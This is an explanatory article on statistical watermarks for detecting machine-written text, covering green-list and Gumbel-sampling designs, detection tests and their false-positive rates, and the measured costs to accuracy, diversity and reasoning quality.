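# Is Watermarking a Durable Way to Detect Machine-Written Text? Access to the Generator and the Effect on Output Quality

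## How a watermark gets into text and who can put it there

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a language model leaves in its choice of words so that its text can be told apart from human writing. Readers cannot see the pattern, but someone who has the key, a secret number that determines the pattern, can test a passage for it and estimate the likelihood that the model wrote at least part of the passage.

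*Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, dates most watermarking research to 2023 and after, and companies took up the technique later. The *2025 Winter AI Safety Index*, published in December 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found a statistical text watermark at only one of the eight leading developers, Google. By October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had each announced one (*How Claude’s text watermark works*, 2026; *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*). Both did so to comply with a European Union law that requires providers (the companies that run models and serve their output) to mark generated text.

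### From scores to words

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and 200 tokens make about 150 English words. At each step the model processes the text so far and computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities when it is high and sharpens them when it is low. The result is the next-token distribution. Separate software, called the sampler, picks one token from that distribution and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

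The sampler normally uses a random number to choose the next token. Anthropic gives the example opening "The weather today was cold and". If "grey" and "overcast" were the only options and equally likely, the sampler would draw a number between 0 and 1, then choose "grey" if it was below 0.5 and "overcast" otherwise. Real distributions cover many thousands of tokens, so samplers often trim them first. A top-k setting keeps only the k most likely tokens, and a top-p setting keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p.

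The provider can add a watermark at this point in broadly two ways. It can raise the logits of some tokens before the draw, which changes the probabilities. Or it can leave the probabilities alone and replace the random number with one computed from the key and the few preceding words. Anthropic describes the second method for Claude. The computed numbers look random to anyone without the key, but a tester who has it can recompute them from the text and check whether the words that follow agree with them more often than expected by chance.

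### Why the mark needs open choices

Neither method can add a signal where only one token fits. Anthropic gives the example "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", where the next word has to be "Mathematica" and no key should change that.

Entropy measures how uncertain a choice is. For a next-token distribution with probabilities p, it is the sum of −p log₂ p over all tokens, in bits. It is zero when one token is certain and exactly 1 bit when two tokens are equally likely. A 99/1 split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.08 bits, so a watermark needs about twelve such choices to get as much room for its signal as one 50/50 choice provides.

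*TextSeal2* (2026) proves this limit for distortion-free watermarks, which leave every token's probability unchanged when averaged over all possible keys. The paper, which presents a watermark of this type, shows that none of them can provide more evidence from a token than the entropy they remove there. In the weather example, if one key settles the choice completely, the same opening will lead to "grey" every time. Another key would lead to "overcast", and across all keys the two words still come up equally often. But under the key in use, the choice has lost one bit of entropy, so a tester can gain at most one bit of evidence from that word. A distortion-free watermark can therefore still reduce diversity, meaning how much a model's answers differ when someone repeats the same request, which users may care about.

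Some kinds of text are therefore much easier to watermark than others. In *Detecting AI fingerprints*, a guide for the Brookings Institution, Srinivasan (2024) says that a children's story is easy to mark, correct code or a solved homework problem is harder, and a recital of the Declaration of Independence is impossible, because there is only one right way to write it. Similarly, Anthropic says that if Claude corrects only the grammar of a human draft, it may change too few words for the watermark to be detected.

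Temperature also affects how much room there is for a watermark. If two tokens have probabilities of 99% and 1% at a temperature of 1, they have probabilities of about 91% and 9% at a temperature of 2, and the entropy rises from 0.08 to 0.44 bits. As the temperature approaches zero, the sampler takes the top token every time, which leaves no choices that a watermark could influence. Settings that look unrelated to watermarking can therefore interfere with it. Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that six older Claude models may not reliably carry the mark when a customer changes the default temperature, top-p or top-k setting.

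### Detection as a statistical test

To look for a watermark, a tester needs the text, the key and the model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Puccetti notes that the tester does not need the model itself. The tester starts by assuming the writer did not use the key, scores how well the words fit the key's pattern, and flags the text if the score passes a threshold.

In Puccetti's worked example, the key divides the vocabulary into two halves at every step, and the model favours one of them. Someone writing without knowing the key would use about 50 favoured tokens in every 100, with a standard deviation of 5. A watermarked passage of 100 tokens about a species of turtle had 72. That is 4.4 standard deviations above the expected number, and chance alone would produce a count at least that high about five times in a million. The test flagged the passage because its threshold was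 4.0. An unmarked continuation of the same prompt had 51 favoured tokens out of 91, only 1.15 standard deviations above the expected number, so the test did not flag it.

Detection depends heavily on the length of the text. If the marked passage had stopped after 25 tokens with the same share of favoured ones, it would have had 18 favoured tokens, compared with the 12.5 expected by chance. That is 2.2 standard deviations above chance, well short of the threshold, even though the watermark would be just as strong.

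Raising the threshold reduces false positives but misses more marked texts. The false-positive rate is the share of unmarked texts that the test wrongly flags. At a threshold of 4.0 it is, in theory, about 3 in 100,000. A tester willing to accept 1 in 100 could lower the threshold to about 2.3, which a text with 62 favoured tokens out of 100 would pass, and would catch many more short or edited texts. The detection rate, the share of marked texts that the test flags, therefore means little without the false-positive rate. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's test catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a false-positive target of 1%.

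A test with a 1% false-alarm rate will flag about 100 of every 10,000 essays that students wrote themselves. The share of accusations that are false depends on how many watermarked essays are in the same pile. If there are 500 and the test detects 80% of them, it flags 400 of those as well, and one accusation in five is false. If there are only 100, it flags 80 of them, and most of the accusations are false. Srinivasan judges even a 1% rate unlikely to be good enough for education or spam filtering. A stricter threshold of 4.0 brings the expected number of false alarms among the 10,000 essays below one, but the test then misses more watermarked essays, especially short ones.

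A negative result proves very little. A person may have written the text, or it may be too short for reliable detection, heavily edited, or generated by another company's model with a different key.

### What is not a watermark in this sense

People use the word "watermark" loosely, and sometimes apply it to metadata and hidden characters, which have quite different strengths. Metadata is information attached to a file. Anthropic, for instance, adds a cryptographically signed note to image files that Claude produces, under an open standard called C2PA. Such a note can hold more detail than a watermark and is very hard to forge, but it works only in file formats with a place to put it, and Puccetti counts it as easy to remove. A text watermark is in the words themselves, so it stays with a paragraph that someone copies into an email. It doesn't use hidden characters.

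Style classifiers, such as Pangram's, look for habits of phrasing typical of AI models. They need no key and no help from a provider.

Visible labels also cause some confusion in counts of which companies mark their text. The Future of Life Institute credits DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud with marking text, but it bases this on a Chinese standard that requires explicit labels, which anyone can delete.

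### Who controls the generator

Since the mark goes in while the model is writing, what a party can do depends on how much of the generator it controls.

People who have a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, have the most control over watermarking. They can run the model on their own machines with their own sampler and choose whether to add a watermark. They can also train the model further, which could build a watermark into the weights or remove one. Anyone with suitable hardware has this control over an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral as developers that publish the weights of their frontier models.

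A provider that keeps its weights private also controls the logits and the sampler, which is all it needs to watermark every reply it serves. Customers may be able to raise the temperature, but they cannot replace the sampler. A company that hosts someone else's open-weight model has much the same control over its own service, but its customers can leave and run the model themselves.

Most people, including teachers, editors, social networks and the user who asked for the text, have only the finished text and cannot add this kind of watermark to it. A post-hoc watermark can be added by having a second model rewrite the text, but somebody has to control that model. Most people can test for a watermark only if the provider shares the key or runs a detection service. Few such services exist, and OpenAI is starting with access for researchers. Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking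 rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, reports that Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher who proposed an early watermark in 2022, is "disappointed" that the public still has no effective detection tools.

Removing a watermark, however, doesn't require access to the generator, because anyone with the text can change the words. Light editing probably leaves some of the mark in place, according to Anthropic, but a rewrite that replaces every word destroys it.

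### What "durable" would require

OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) calls the watermarks in its images durable because they can survive a screenshot or format change that removes metadata. That standard is too narrow for a method of detecting machine-written text in general.

Even a perfect watermark in one company's output doesn't help detect text from a model without a watermark, so a person who wants to avoid detection can use such a model. Srinivasan thinks the realistic goal is to identify most of the text that popular models produce, and expects watermarks to be of limited use where the stakes are high.

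The mark also has to survive what people ordinarily do to text, including cutting, paraphrasing, translating and mixing it with their own writing. But Puccetti warns that if a mark withstands heavy editing, a malicious editor can reverse the meaning of a passage, leave the mark intact and blame the provider for the result.

The watermark also has to leave the output as good as it was, since providers decide whether to embed it and users can leave if quality drops. The damage could show in a single answer, as a worse choice of word, or only across many answers, as lost diversity. This requirement conflicts with the need to survive editing, because a stronger pattern leaves more evidence after edits but requires either pushing the model towards words it would otherwise have picked less often or making its choices less random.

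## The green-list watermark of 2023 and the quality it costs

The turtle passage that Puccetti's test flagged carried a green-list watermark. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed this design for companies that run their own models, and much of the later research on text watermarking starts from it. The watermark raises some logits before each token is drawn. Studies of how watermarks affect text quality nearly always include it.

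### Building the lists and counting them

For every new token, the provider's software goes through four steps:

1. It puts the key and the last few tokens through a hash function, which turns them into a number that looks random but comes out the same whenever the input is the same.
2. It uses that number to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list holds a fraction γ of all tokens, typically a half or a quarter.
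3. It adds a constant, δ, to the logit of every green token.
4. It turns the logits into probabilities in the usual way and draws a token.

The lists change with the preceding words, so the word "grey" can be on the green list in one sentence and on the red list in the next, and no word becomes suspiciously common.

A stricter version of the rule bans red tokens altogether. This makes the watermark easy to detect, because a person writing without the key would avoid every red token in a 16-token sentence only once in 65,536 tries. But the model could not write "Obama" after "Barack" whenever that token was red. With a bonus for green tokens instead of a ban, a red token is still chosen if its logit is far above the rest, and the bonus mostly affects choices between tokens with similar logits.

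If the hash uses only one preceding token, an outsider could collect marked text, note which tokens follow each word unusually often, and reconstruct much of the lists without the key. Using five makes this impractical, but each edited word then changes the lists for the next five tokens, which weakens the mark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest using two or three.

The tester rebuilds every list with the key and counts the green tokens. If G of the T tokens are green, the test statistic is

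z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The z-score is the number of standard deviations above chance, as in the turtle example. Suppose γ is 0.5 and a 200-token passage has 130 green tokens. Chance would give 100, with a standard deviation of 7.07, so z is 30/7.07, or about 4.2, just over the usual threshold of 4.0. Repetition can distort the score because the same sequence of words always gets the same colour. A human essay that mentions Barack Obama forty times might collect forty green tokens from one coincidence. Counting each repeated sequence only once avoids this problem.

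In the original experiments, OPT-1.3B, a small open-weight model, continued about 500 news-like web texts by 200 tokens each. With γ at 0.5 and δ at 2, the test detected the watermark in 98.4% of the continuations at a threshold of 4.0, and they averaged 159.5 green tokens. Most of the misses were low-entropy texts, such as passages the model had memorised and hockey reports full of dates and times. The test can also work after a fair amount of editing. In a 1,000-token text written under the ban, with one preceding token in the hash, changing 200 tokens in the most damaging way could turn at most 400 tokens red. The other 600 green tokens would still give a z of 6.3.

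### Where the damage comes from

Adding δ to a logit multiplies that token's weight by e^δ, and the red tokens lose probability to make room. If the green tokens together had probability p before the change, their probability afterwards is

p′ = e^δ p / (1 + (e^δ − 1)p)

as Wang, He and colleagues show in *Beyond Heuristic Tuning* (2026). With δ at 2, e^δ is about 7.4, so a 50/50 choice between a green "grey" and a red "overcast" becomes 88/12. The text is no worse for it, since either word would do, and the tester gains a good deal of evidence.

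Suppose the next token is a digit in a calculation, and the model gives the right digit a probability of 99% and a wrong one 1%. If the wrong digit is green and the right one red, the chance of the wrong digit rises to about 7%. With γ at 0.5, this happens in roughly a quarter of such choices. In another quarter, the right digit is green and the wrong one red, and the risk drops to 0.14%. In the remaining half, both digits have the same colour and the risk stays at 1%. On average, the risk of error rises from 1% to about 2.3%. A solution with 100 such steps would be free of errors 37% of the time without the watermark and 10% of the time with it.

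The actual loss may be smaller, because real models sometimes correct a wrong token and samplers often trim unlikely ones. A top-p setting of 0.95 removes the wrong digit only if the trimming comes before the bonus. After the bonus, the right digit has only 93% of the probability, so trimming at that point leaves the wrong one in the draw.

By this arithmetic, the watermark should do little harm to a story but much more to a program or a calculation, where one wrong token can make the whole result wrong.

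### Why perplexity is a poor guide

Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured quality by perplexity, which reflects how poorly a second model predicts a text. It is e raised to the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the second model assigns to each token. They found that a strong watermark could distort text but a moderate one had a negligible effect.

Perplexity is an average over all tokens, so it barely reflects errors in the few on which a task depends. Suppose a 200-token solution is wrong because a token with a probability of 1% replaced the right one, which had 99%. Its perplexity rises by only 2.3%, for example from 3.4 to 3.5. Predictable text also has low perplexity, whatever its merits. In two of the examples printed in the 2023 paper, the watermarked continuation has a much lower perplexity than the unwatermarked one (1.9 against 3.2, and 4.1 against 9.2), but this does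 not prove that the watermark improved the writing.

Later tests confirm that perplexity is not a reliable guide to accuracy. *Enhancing Watermarking Quality for LLMs via Contextual Generation States Awareness* (2025) reports no significant difference in perplexity between marked and unmarked answers but clear gaps in accuracy, including on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (2026), Rieff, Staab and colleagues found that a green-list watermark clearly raised the perplexity of Gemma-3-12B's medical answers without lowering their accuracy, whereas a different watermark lowered UltraMedical-70B's accuracy by 31 points with only a moderate change in perplexity.

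By 2024 researchers were testing watermarks on actual tasks. WaterBench, a benchmark by Tu and colleagues, compares watermarks on nine tasks, with all of them set to the same strength. Rieff and colleagues summarise its result as a considerable drop in how well models follow instructions. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (Verma, Phan and Trivedi, 2025) cites two 2024 studies, one of them Ajith, Singh and Pruthi's study of downstream tasks, for losses of 10–20% in task accuracy.

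A single quality figure for the green-list watermark can mislead, because scores depend on the variant and the task. *WaterSearch* (Lin, Shao and colleagues, 2025) ran WaterBench tasks on Qwen2.5-7B with several variants, all tuned to catch about 95% of marked text. On one short-answer task, the variant that bans words outside the green list scored 4.5, while the one that only gives green-list words a bonus scored 41.0. On an open-ended task the ban did better, with 13.3 against 6.4.

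### Programs and translations

Code gives the clearest evidence of harm, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Entropy*, tested StarCoder, an open code model, on two sets of short Python problems. With a green-list watermark, the share of problems it solved on the first attempt fell from 33.4% to 25.3% on HumanEval and from 37.8% to 24.2% on MBPP.

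*Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (Le, Ritter and Goyal, 2026) reports a larger loss with CodeLlama-7B, whose success rate on MBPP fell from 33.8% to 15.0%. The detector still caught only 31% of the marked programs. When another model continued news articles, a green list raised perplexity only from 3.4 to 3.6, and the detector caught 92% of the texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. The researchers tuned the watermark separately for each task, so the two results do not isolate the effect of the text type. The difference between them is nevertheless in the direction the arithmetic suggests.

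The same study found a different problem with translation. German sentences translated into English had the same quality score, 87.4, with and without the green list, but the detector caught only 37% of the watermarked translations, and more than 40% of the texts it flagged were human-written. Joining eight to ten sentences into a paragraph did not solve the problem, as the detector caught only 11% of the watermarked paragraphs at a 1% false-positive rate. A watermark may therefore leave the quality of a translated article unchanged and still go undetected.

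### Medical answers, reasoning and refusals

The 2026 study by Rieff and colleagues is the most detailed on factual accuracy. They gave six open-weight models 2,000 questions in the style of US medical licensing exams and asked for written reasoning. Where possible, they strengthened each watermark until it reached about 99% detection at a 1% false-positive rate. With a green-list watermark, accuracy fell from 91.0% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 81.5% to 80.3% for Phi-4-14B. It fell further for Llama-3.1-8B, from 72.8% to 64.5%, and for OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model, from 73.8% to 54.9%. Neither size nor medical training explains the pattern, because UltraMedical-70B, another medical model of the same size, lost only 1.4 points.

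Differences of a point or two in benchmark scores may be noise. Results on code tests vary especially widely because a small change in formatting can make a program fail. *TextSeal* (2026), a paper on watermarking and tracing model output, therefore runs its benchmarks with five random seeds for unmarked text and five keys for marked text.

A watermark can also worsen a model's reasoning while barely changing its accuracy. Rieff and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to find errors in the written explanations, and a physician annotated 650 samples as a check. The model and the physician agreed well on invented terms and less well on misused ones. With a green list on Phi-4-14B, the share of answers that were correct but had at least one flaw in the explanation rose from 11.4% to 20.9%, while accuracy hardly changed. Errors across the five watermarks in the study included "plutonium channels"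 for potassium channels and an antibiotic that does not exist.

A bad token can also change what the model writes next. *Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer* (2026) argues that green lists can disrupt the private reasoning that some models write before they answer. Rieff and colleagues tested this on four such models. When a strong green list (δ = 5) covered both the reasoning and the answer, Qwen-3.5-27B's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 77.1%. The four models kept returning to points they had already settled, and their total output grew by 36–69%. When a green list of the same strength covered only the final answer, Qwen scored 94.1% and the detector still caught 98.8% of its answers. Since users usually see only the final answer, a provider loses little by leaving the reasoning unmarked.

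The effect on safety training is harder to predict. Verma and colleagues compared a green list with Gumbel sampling, a distortion-free method that uses the key to drive the random draw, on models of 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. Both methods reduced truthfulness, the green list more so. Phi-3-Mini's rate of refusing harmless requests rose by 14.2% with the green list and 43.5% with Gumbel sampling. Qwen2-7B instead refused fewer harmless requests, but its unsafe answers rose by 1.2% and 3.9% respectively. Choosing the marked outputs with the lowest perplexity did not reverse these changes and worked no better than choosing at random.

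All of this evidence comes from open-weight models, most of them much smaller than the ones leading companies offer. Outside researchers can rarely add a watermark to a closed model, so they cannot easily check whether watermarking lowers output quality less in the largest models.

### Green lists and distortion-free marks at equal detection

Watermarks should be compared at the same detection rate, since a watermark that nobody can detect may leave quality unchanged. Distortion-free designs do not always reach the detection rate that a green list can. The table gives results from Rieff and colleagues for the green list and for SynthID, Google's design, which runs candidate tokens through key-driven knockout rounds. SynthID is distortion-free with two candidates per match, and strengthening it with more candidates makes it easier to detect but distorts the probabilities. Each cell shows the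 detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate, then the accuracy on the medical questions, both in per cent. For the green list and strengthened SynthID, the results are for the weakest setting that reached 98% detection, or the strongest listed if none did.

| Model | Accuracy unmarked | Green list | SynthID, distortion-free | SynthID, strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 68.2 | 99.4 / 68.8 | 91.1 / 69.5 | 98.9 / 69.5 |
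| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.8 | 99.2 / 64.5 | 85.9 / 71.7 | 98.3 / 65.0 |
| Phi-4-14B | 81.5 | 99.2 / 80.3 | 48.4 / 81.2 | 99.1 / 79.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.0 | 99.1 / 90.4 | 38.3 / 89.8 | 93.4 / 90.3 |
| UltraMedical-70B | 86.6 | 99.1 / 85.2 | 67.4 / 87.0 | 98.8 / 76.8 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 73.8 | 98.8 / 54.9 | 22.9 / 75.9 | 93.3 / 59.2 |

The distortion-free version preserved accuracy well but missed more than half of the marked answers from three of the six models. Once strengthened to a similar detection rate, SynthID did about as well as the green list on the first three models and clearly worse on UltraMedical-70B. For OpenBioLLM-70B, the nearest comparison is a green list with δ at 4, which again did better than SynthID, with 95.9% detection and 63.2% accuracy. DipMark, another distortion-free design, harmed the reasoning least, but its detection rate on these questions ranged from 25% to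 90%, so some of its advantage comes from being a weaker watermark. It still significantly increased flawed reasoning in Phi-4-14B. This is consistent with DipMark's guarantee, which holds on average over all keys, because the experiment used only one key.

Distortion-free designs do better on longer, more open answers. *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) compared watermarks at 95% detection on 200-token replies that Llama-3.1-8B wrote to everyday questions. Gumbel sampling and a related new design kept perplexity lower than methods that limit the distortion under each key, as a green list does. They also ranked well on a mix of code and mathematics problems. But their answers were much less varied, and Gumbel sampling returned the same text every time for the same prompt and key. The paper also proves that the green list gives the strongest expected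 signal for a given distance between the marked and original distributions under one key. The green list is therefore a sensible choice for a provider that cares about varied answers, even though it distorts each distribution.

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking*, compared nine methods in six languages, with detection rates of 96% or more at a 5% false-positive rate. The green list shifted median perplexity by 1.29, Gumbel sampling by 1.31 and distortion-free SynthID by 0.46. Gumbel sampling shifted a measure of repeated wording eleven times as much as the green list did. The models had only 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The study did not test whether answers were correct, so it is better evidence of watermarking's effect on style than on usefulness.

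### Weaker and more selective marks

Defenders of the green list can reply that a provider need not use a damaging δ. At δ = 1, the 50/50 choice becomes 73/27 instead of 88/12, and the wrong digit with a 1% chance rises to 2.7% instead of 7%. Wang and colleagues measure distortion by the KL divergence, a standard distance between two distributions, and approximate it as

D = δγ′ − ln(1 + γ(e^δ − 1))

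where γ′ is the share of green tokens after the bonus. With γ at 0.5, D is 0.33 at δ = 2 and 0.11 at δ = 1, so halving δ removes two thirds of the distortion. But the excess of green tokens also shrinks, from 38 to 23 in every 100 open choices, and the tester needs about 2.7 times as much text to reach the same z.

The experiments show the same trade-off between detection and quality. In the 2023 tests on 200-token passages, lowering δ from 2 to 1 cut detection from 98.4% to 76.7%. In the medical study, the same change raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 64.5% to 69.6%, about three points below its unmarked score, but cut detection from 99% to 63%. Llama-3.1-70B gained only 0.4 points of accuracy, while detection fell from 71% to 22%. A provider would therefore have to choose δ separately for each model.

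Another option is to leave the risky tokens alone, as Lee and colleagues proposed for code in 2024 with a method called SWEET. It computes the entropy at each step and adds δ only where the entropy exceeds a threshold, and the detector counts only those positions. After "import numpy as", where "np" is almost certain, SWEET does nothing. In tests by Gu and colleagues, it raised StarCoder's success on HumanEval from the green list's 25.3% to 30.1%, against 33.4% unmarked, and detection at a 5% false-positive rate rose from 65% to 79%. On MBPP it recovered more than half of the lost accuracy, but detection fell from 72% to 54%. Le and colleagues tested CodeLlama-7B on MBPP and found that SWEET recovered almost all of the lost accuracy, reaching 33.2%, with twice the green list's detection rate. SWEET did not help with translated paragraphs, of which it detected only 10%.

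Selective marking also removes one of the green list's main advantages, which is that text can be tested without the model. To know which tokens had high entropy, the tester has to run the original model over the text. A provider must then do all the testing itself or give others its model, and testing large amounts of text takes a lot of computation. A smaller model can be used instead, with some loss of detection. Gu and colleagues tried this with EWD, which marks text like an ordinary green list but gives high-entropy tokens more weight in the count. Replacing the 15.5-billion-parameter model with one of 1 billion reduced detection from 78% to 75% on HumanEval and from 68% to 57% on MBPP. Their own solution, a small network that only predicts whether entropy is high or low, came close to SWEET on both quality and detection with a detector of 130 million parameters.

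Providers can also spend more computation on each answer to preserve quality. Verma and colleagues generated two to four watermarked answers and kept the one that a separate model scored highest, which largely restored truthfulness and safety without hurting detection. Lin and colleagues generated five versions of each chunk of text, one of them unmarked, and chose one based on its similarity to the unmarked version and its number of green tokens. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's overall score on their tasks from 17.6 to 21.5. For constrained tasks, Le and colleagues marked the choice between whole sentences instead of single tokens. On the MBPP programming benchmark, they detected 86% of marked programs with almost no loss of correctness. But their method samples 50 candidates to map out the good answers, and the detector needs the model to reproduce those samples.

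## OpenAI's first watermark, built and withheld

The green list watermark works by changing the model's probabilities. A few months before that design appeared, Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist on leave at OpenAI, had found a way to watermark text without changing them. He described the idea publicly in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* in November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, and hoped that OpenAI would build it into future models.

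OpenAI had other ways to recognise its own text. It could have stored every output and checked text against the store on request, but the results might have revealed what other people were using the model for. If the text was something anyone might produce, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers, a match would also have been weak evidence that OpenAI's model had written it. OpenAI released a classifier in early 2023, but it correctly identified only 26% of AI-written text, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI Unveils Tool to Address ChatGPT Cheating Concerns*. In an interview with the AI safety podcast AXRP (2023), Aaronson said to expect classifiers to get worse as models improve, because a language model's whole purpose is to write what a human would write.

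### A race between tokens

Aaronson's watermark replaces only the final draw. For each candidate token, the software puts the key, the candidate and the few tokens before it through a pseudorandom function, which works like the green list's hash and returns a number R between 0 and 1. The sampler then computes R^(1/p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the candidate, and emits the token with the largest result. An unlikely token has a large exponent, which makes the result much smaller, so it can be chosen only if its R is very close to 1.

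This rule picks each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. *TextSeal2* explains why by treating the choice as a race. Let E = −ln R. If R is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that E is greater than t is e^(−t), so E is an exponential random variable with mean 1. Since −ln(R^(1/p)) equals E/p, the token with the largest R^(1/p) also has the smallest E/p. E/p is the time a runner takes to cover a distance E at speed p, so the rule picks the token that would finish first.

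A token's finishing time is later than t with probability e^(−pt). The chance density of token i finishing at time t while all the others are still running is therefore

pᵢ e^(−pᵢt) × Πⱼ≠ᵢ e^(−pⱼt) = pᵢ e^(−t)

because the probabilities of all the tokens add up to 1. Adding this up over all times from zero to infinity gives pᵢ, the model's own probability for the token.

Statisticians call this calculation the Gumbel-max trick. The negative logarithm of each finishing time, −ln(E/p), equals ln p plus a random term, −ln(−ln R), that follows the Gumbel distribution. This is the Gumbel sampling that Verma et al. and Gloaguen et al. compared with the green list.

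### What the tester measures

The tester uses the key to recompute R for every token in the text. Each token scores −ln(1 − R), which is high when R is close to 1. If the writer did not use the key, R is uniform and the score averages 1, with a standard deviation of 1. Marked text scores higher because the generator chooses tokens with a large R more often.

The table shows two choices. In one, "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely. In the other, the model completes Aaronson's example "The ball rolls down the", with "hill" at 99% and "slope" at 1%.

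| Token | p | R | R^(1/p) | Finishing time E/p | Score if chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 2.3 |
| overcast | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 1.83 | 0.5 |
| hill | 0.99 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.5 |
| slope | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.00003 | 10.5 | 2.3 |

"Grey" is chosen and scores 2.3, well above the average for unmarked text. "Hill" is also chosen but scores only 0.5. "Slope" has a much larger R than "hill", but it would have needed an R above 0.99 to be chosen instead. When one word is nearly certain to be chosen, its R could be almost anything, so its score is about the same as in unmarked text and provides almost no evidence of the watermark.

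A token with probability 1/n that wins its race scores 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n on average. This average is 1 when only one token is possible, 1.5 for a choice between two equally likely tokens and about 2.1 for a choice among four equally likely tokens. For the 99/1 choice, the average is about 1.05.

These averages show how much text a tester needs. The total score of T unmarked tokens is about T, with a standard deviation of √T. If every token were a 50/50 choice, a marked text would exceed that total by 0.5T on average, which reaches four standard deviations at 64 tokens. If only one token in five were a 50/50 choice and the rest were forced, the average excess would be 0.1T, and the tester would need 1,600 tokens. Reducing the average entropy by a factor of five, from 1 bit to 0.2, therefore increases the required length by a factor of 25.

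Aaronson proved that this holds generally. The number of tokens needed grows with 1/δ² × log(1/α), where δ is the average entropy per token and α is the acceptable probability of error. Reducing that probability from one in a thousand to one in a million therefore only doubles the length, while halving the entropy quadruples it. Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a prototype, and Aaronson reported in the lecture that a few hundred tokens seemed to give a reasonable signal.

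The prototype computed R from sequences of five tokens, including the candidate, so changing every tenth token leaves half of the evidence intact. As with the green list, shorter sequences would survive more editing but make the watermark easier to notice.

OpenAI would have had to decide who could run the test. If it published the key, anyone could check a text. But a cheater could then keep editing until the test came out negative, and a rival could put OpenAI's mark on text that OpenAI's models had not generated. If it kept the key secret, outsiders would have to trust its answers. Aaronson did not know how to make a watermark with a public key for testing and a private one for marking. He also did not know how to build the mark into a model's weights, so the method works only where the provider runs the sampler.

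### Same request, same answer

Aaronson says that the method does not reduce output quality. It is distortion-free for single tokens because each token keeps its probability when averaged over all keys. To be distortion-free for whole answers, a watermark must also preserve the probability of every complete answer.

Gumbel sampling can change a model's output when phrases repeat. Suppose an answer contains the same four tokens twice, each time followed by a 50/50 choice between "grey" and "overcast". An unmarked model would produce each of the four combinations a quarter of the time. With Gumbel sampling, both choices use the same values of R, so the answer uses the same word both times. Each choice is still 50/50 across all keys, but the two are no longer independent. Code and long chains of reasoning repeat themselves often enough for this to matter. A provider can fix it by drawing at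 random whenever a sequence recurs, but the detector then gets no evidence from those tokens.

That repair does not help a user who asks the same question again to get a different answer. With the same key and context, every candidate token has the same R and p as before, so the scheme picks the same token. This repeats at each step, so the whole answer is identical, even at a high temperature. Different prompts are affected too, because the scheme will favour the same continuations whenever they lead to the same four tokens.

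Aaronson's remedy was to mix in some true randomness and accept a weaker signal. If the sampler used the key for only half of its draws, the excess score would halve and the tester would need four times as much text. Later designs use the key more efficiently. TextSeal, a watermark from Meta, picks one of two keys at random for each token. The tester does not know which key was used for each token, so it has to average the two scores. *TextSeal2* blends fresh noise into every R, with a setting that adjusts the blend from an ordinary random draw to pure Gumbel sampling. At equal diversity and a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, its detection rate on 100-token answers was 8 to 22 percentage points higher than TextSeal's.

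### A stricter standard from cryptography

Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2024), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, wanted a guarantee that still holds when a user can query the model many times. In their definition, a tester without the key has access to the original model and a second system, which is either another copy of that model or a watermarked version. The tester can send any prompts to both and choose each one after seeing the earlier answers. The watermark is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can do more than negligibly better than guessing at identifying the second system.

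Undetectability rules out any loss of quality that a user could measure. If marked answers scored lower on some benchmark, running the benchmark would reveal the watermark. A user can quickly detect plain Gumbel sampling by sending the same prompt twice and getting the same reply. Christ and colleagues say Aaronson's guarantee holds only until two outputs share a run of tokens as long as the one used to compute R.

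Their own construction avoids reusing random numbers. It generates the opening of each answer with true randomness until the opening is so improbable that the model will almost certainly never write it again. The software then combines the opening with the key to produce the numbers for the text that follows. The tester tries each stretch of a document as a possible opening and checks whether the words after it score unusually high. To make excerpts detectable too, the software starts again with a new stretch whenever enough entropy has built up.

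Detection depends on the empirical entropy of the answer actually given, which is −log₂ of the probability that the model would write exactly that answer. An answer that results from 200 independent 50/50 choices has 200 bits. For an answer of length L, the construction needs empirical entropy on the order of λ√L, where λ is a security parameter, roughly the length of the key. This requirement grows with √L because random fluctuations in the total score do too. In ordinary prose, entropy grows in proportion to length, so a long enough answer meets the requirement. The length needed scales with the inverse square of the entropy per token, as in Aaronson's theorem.

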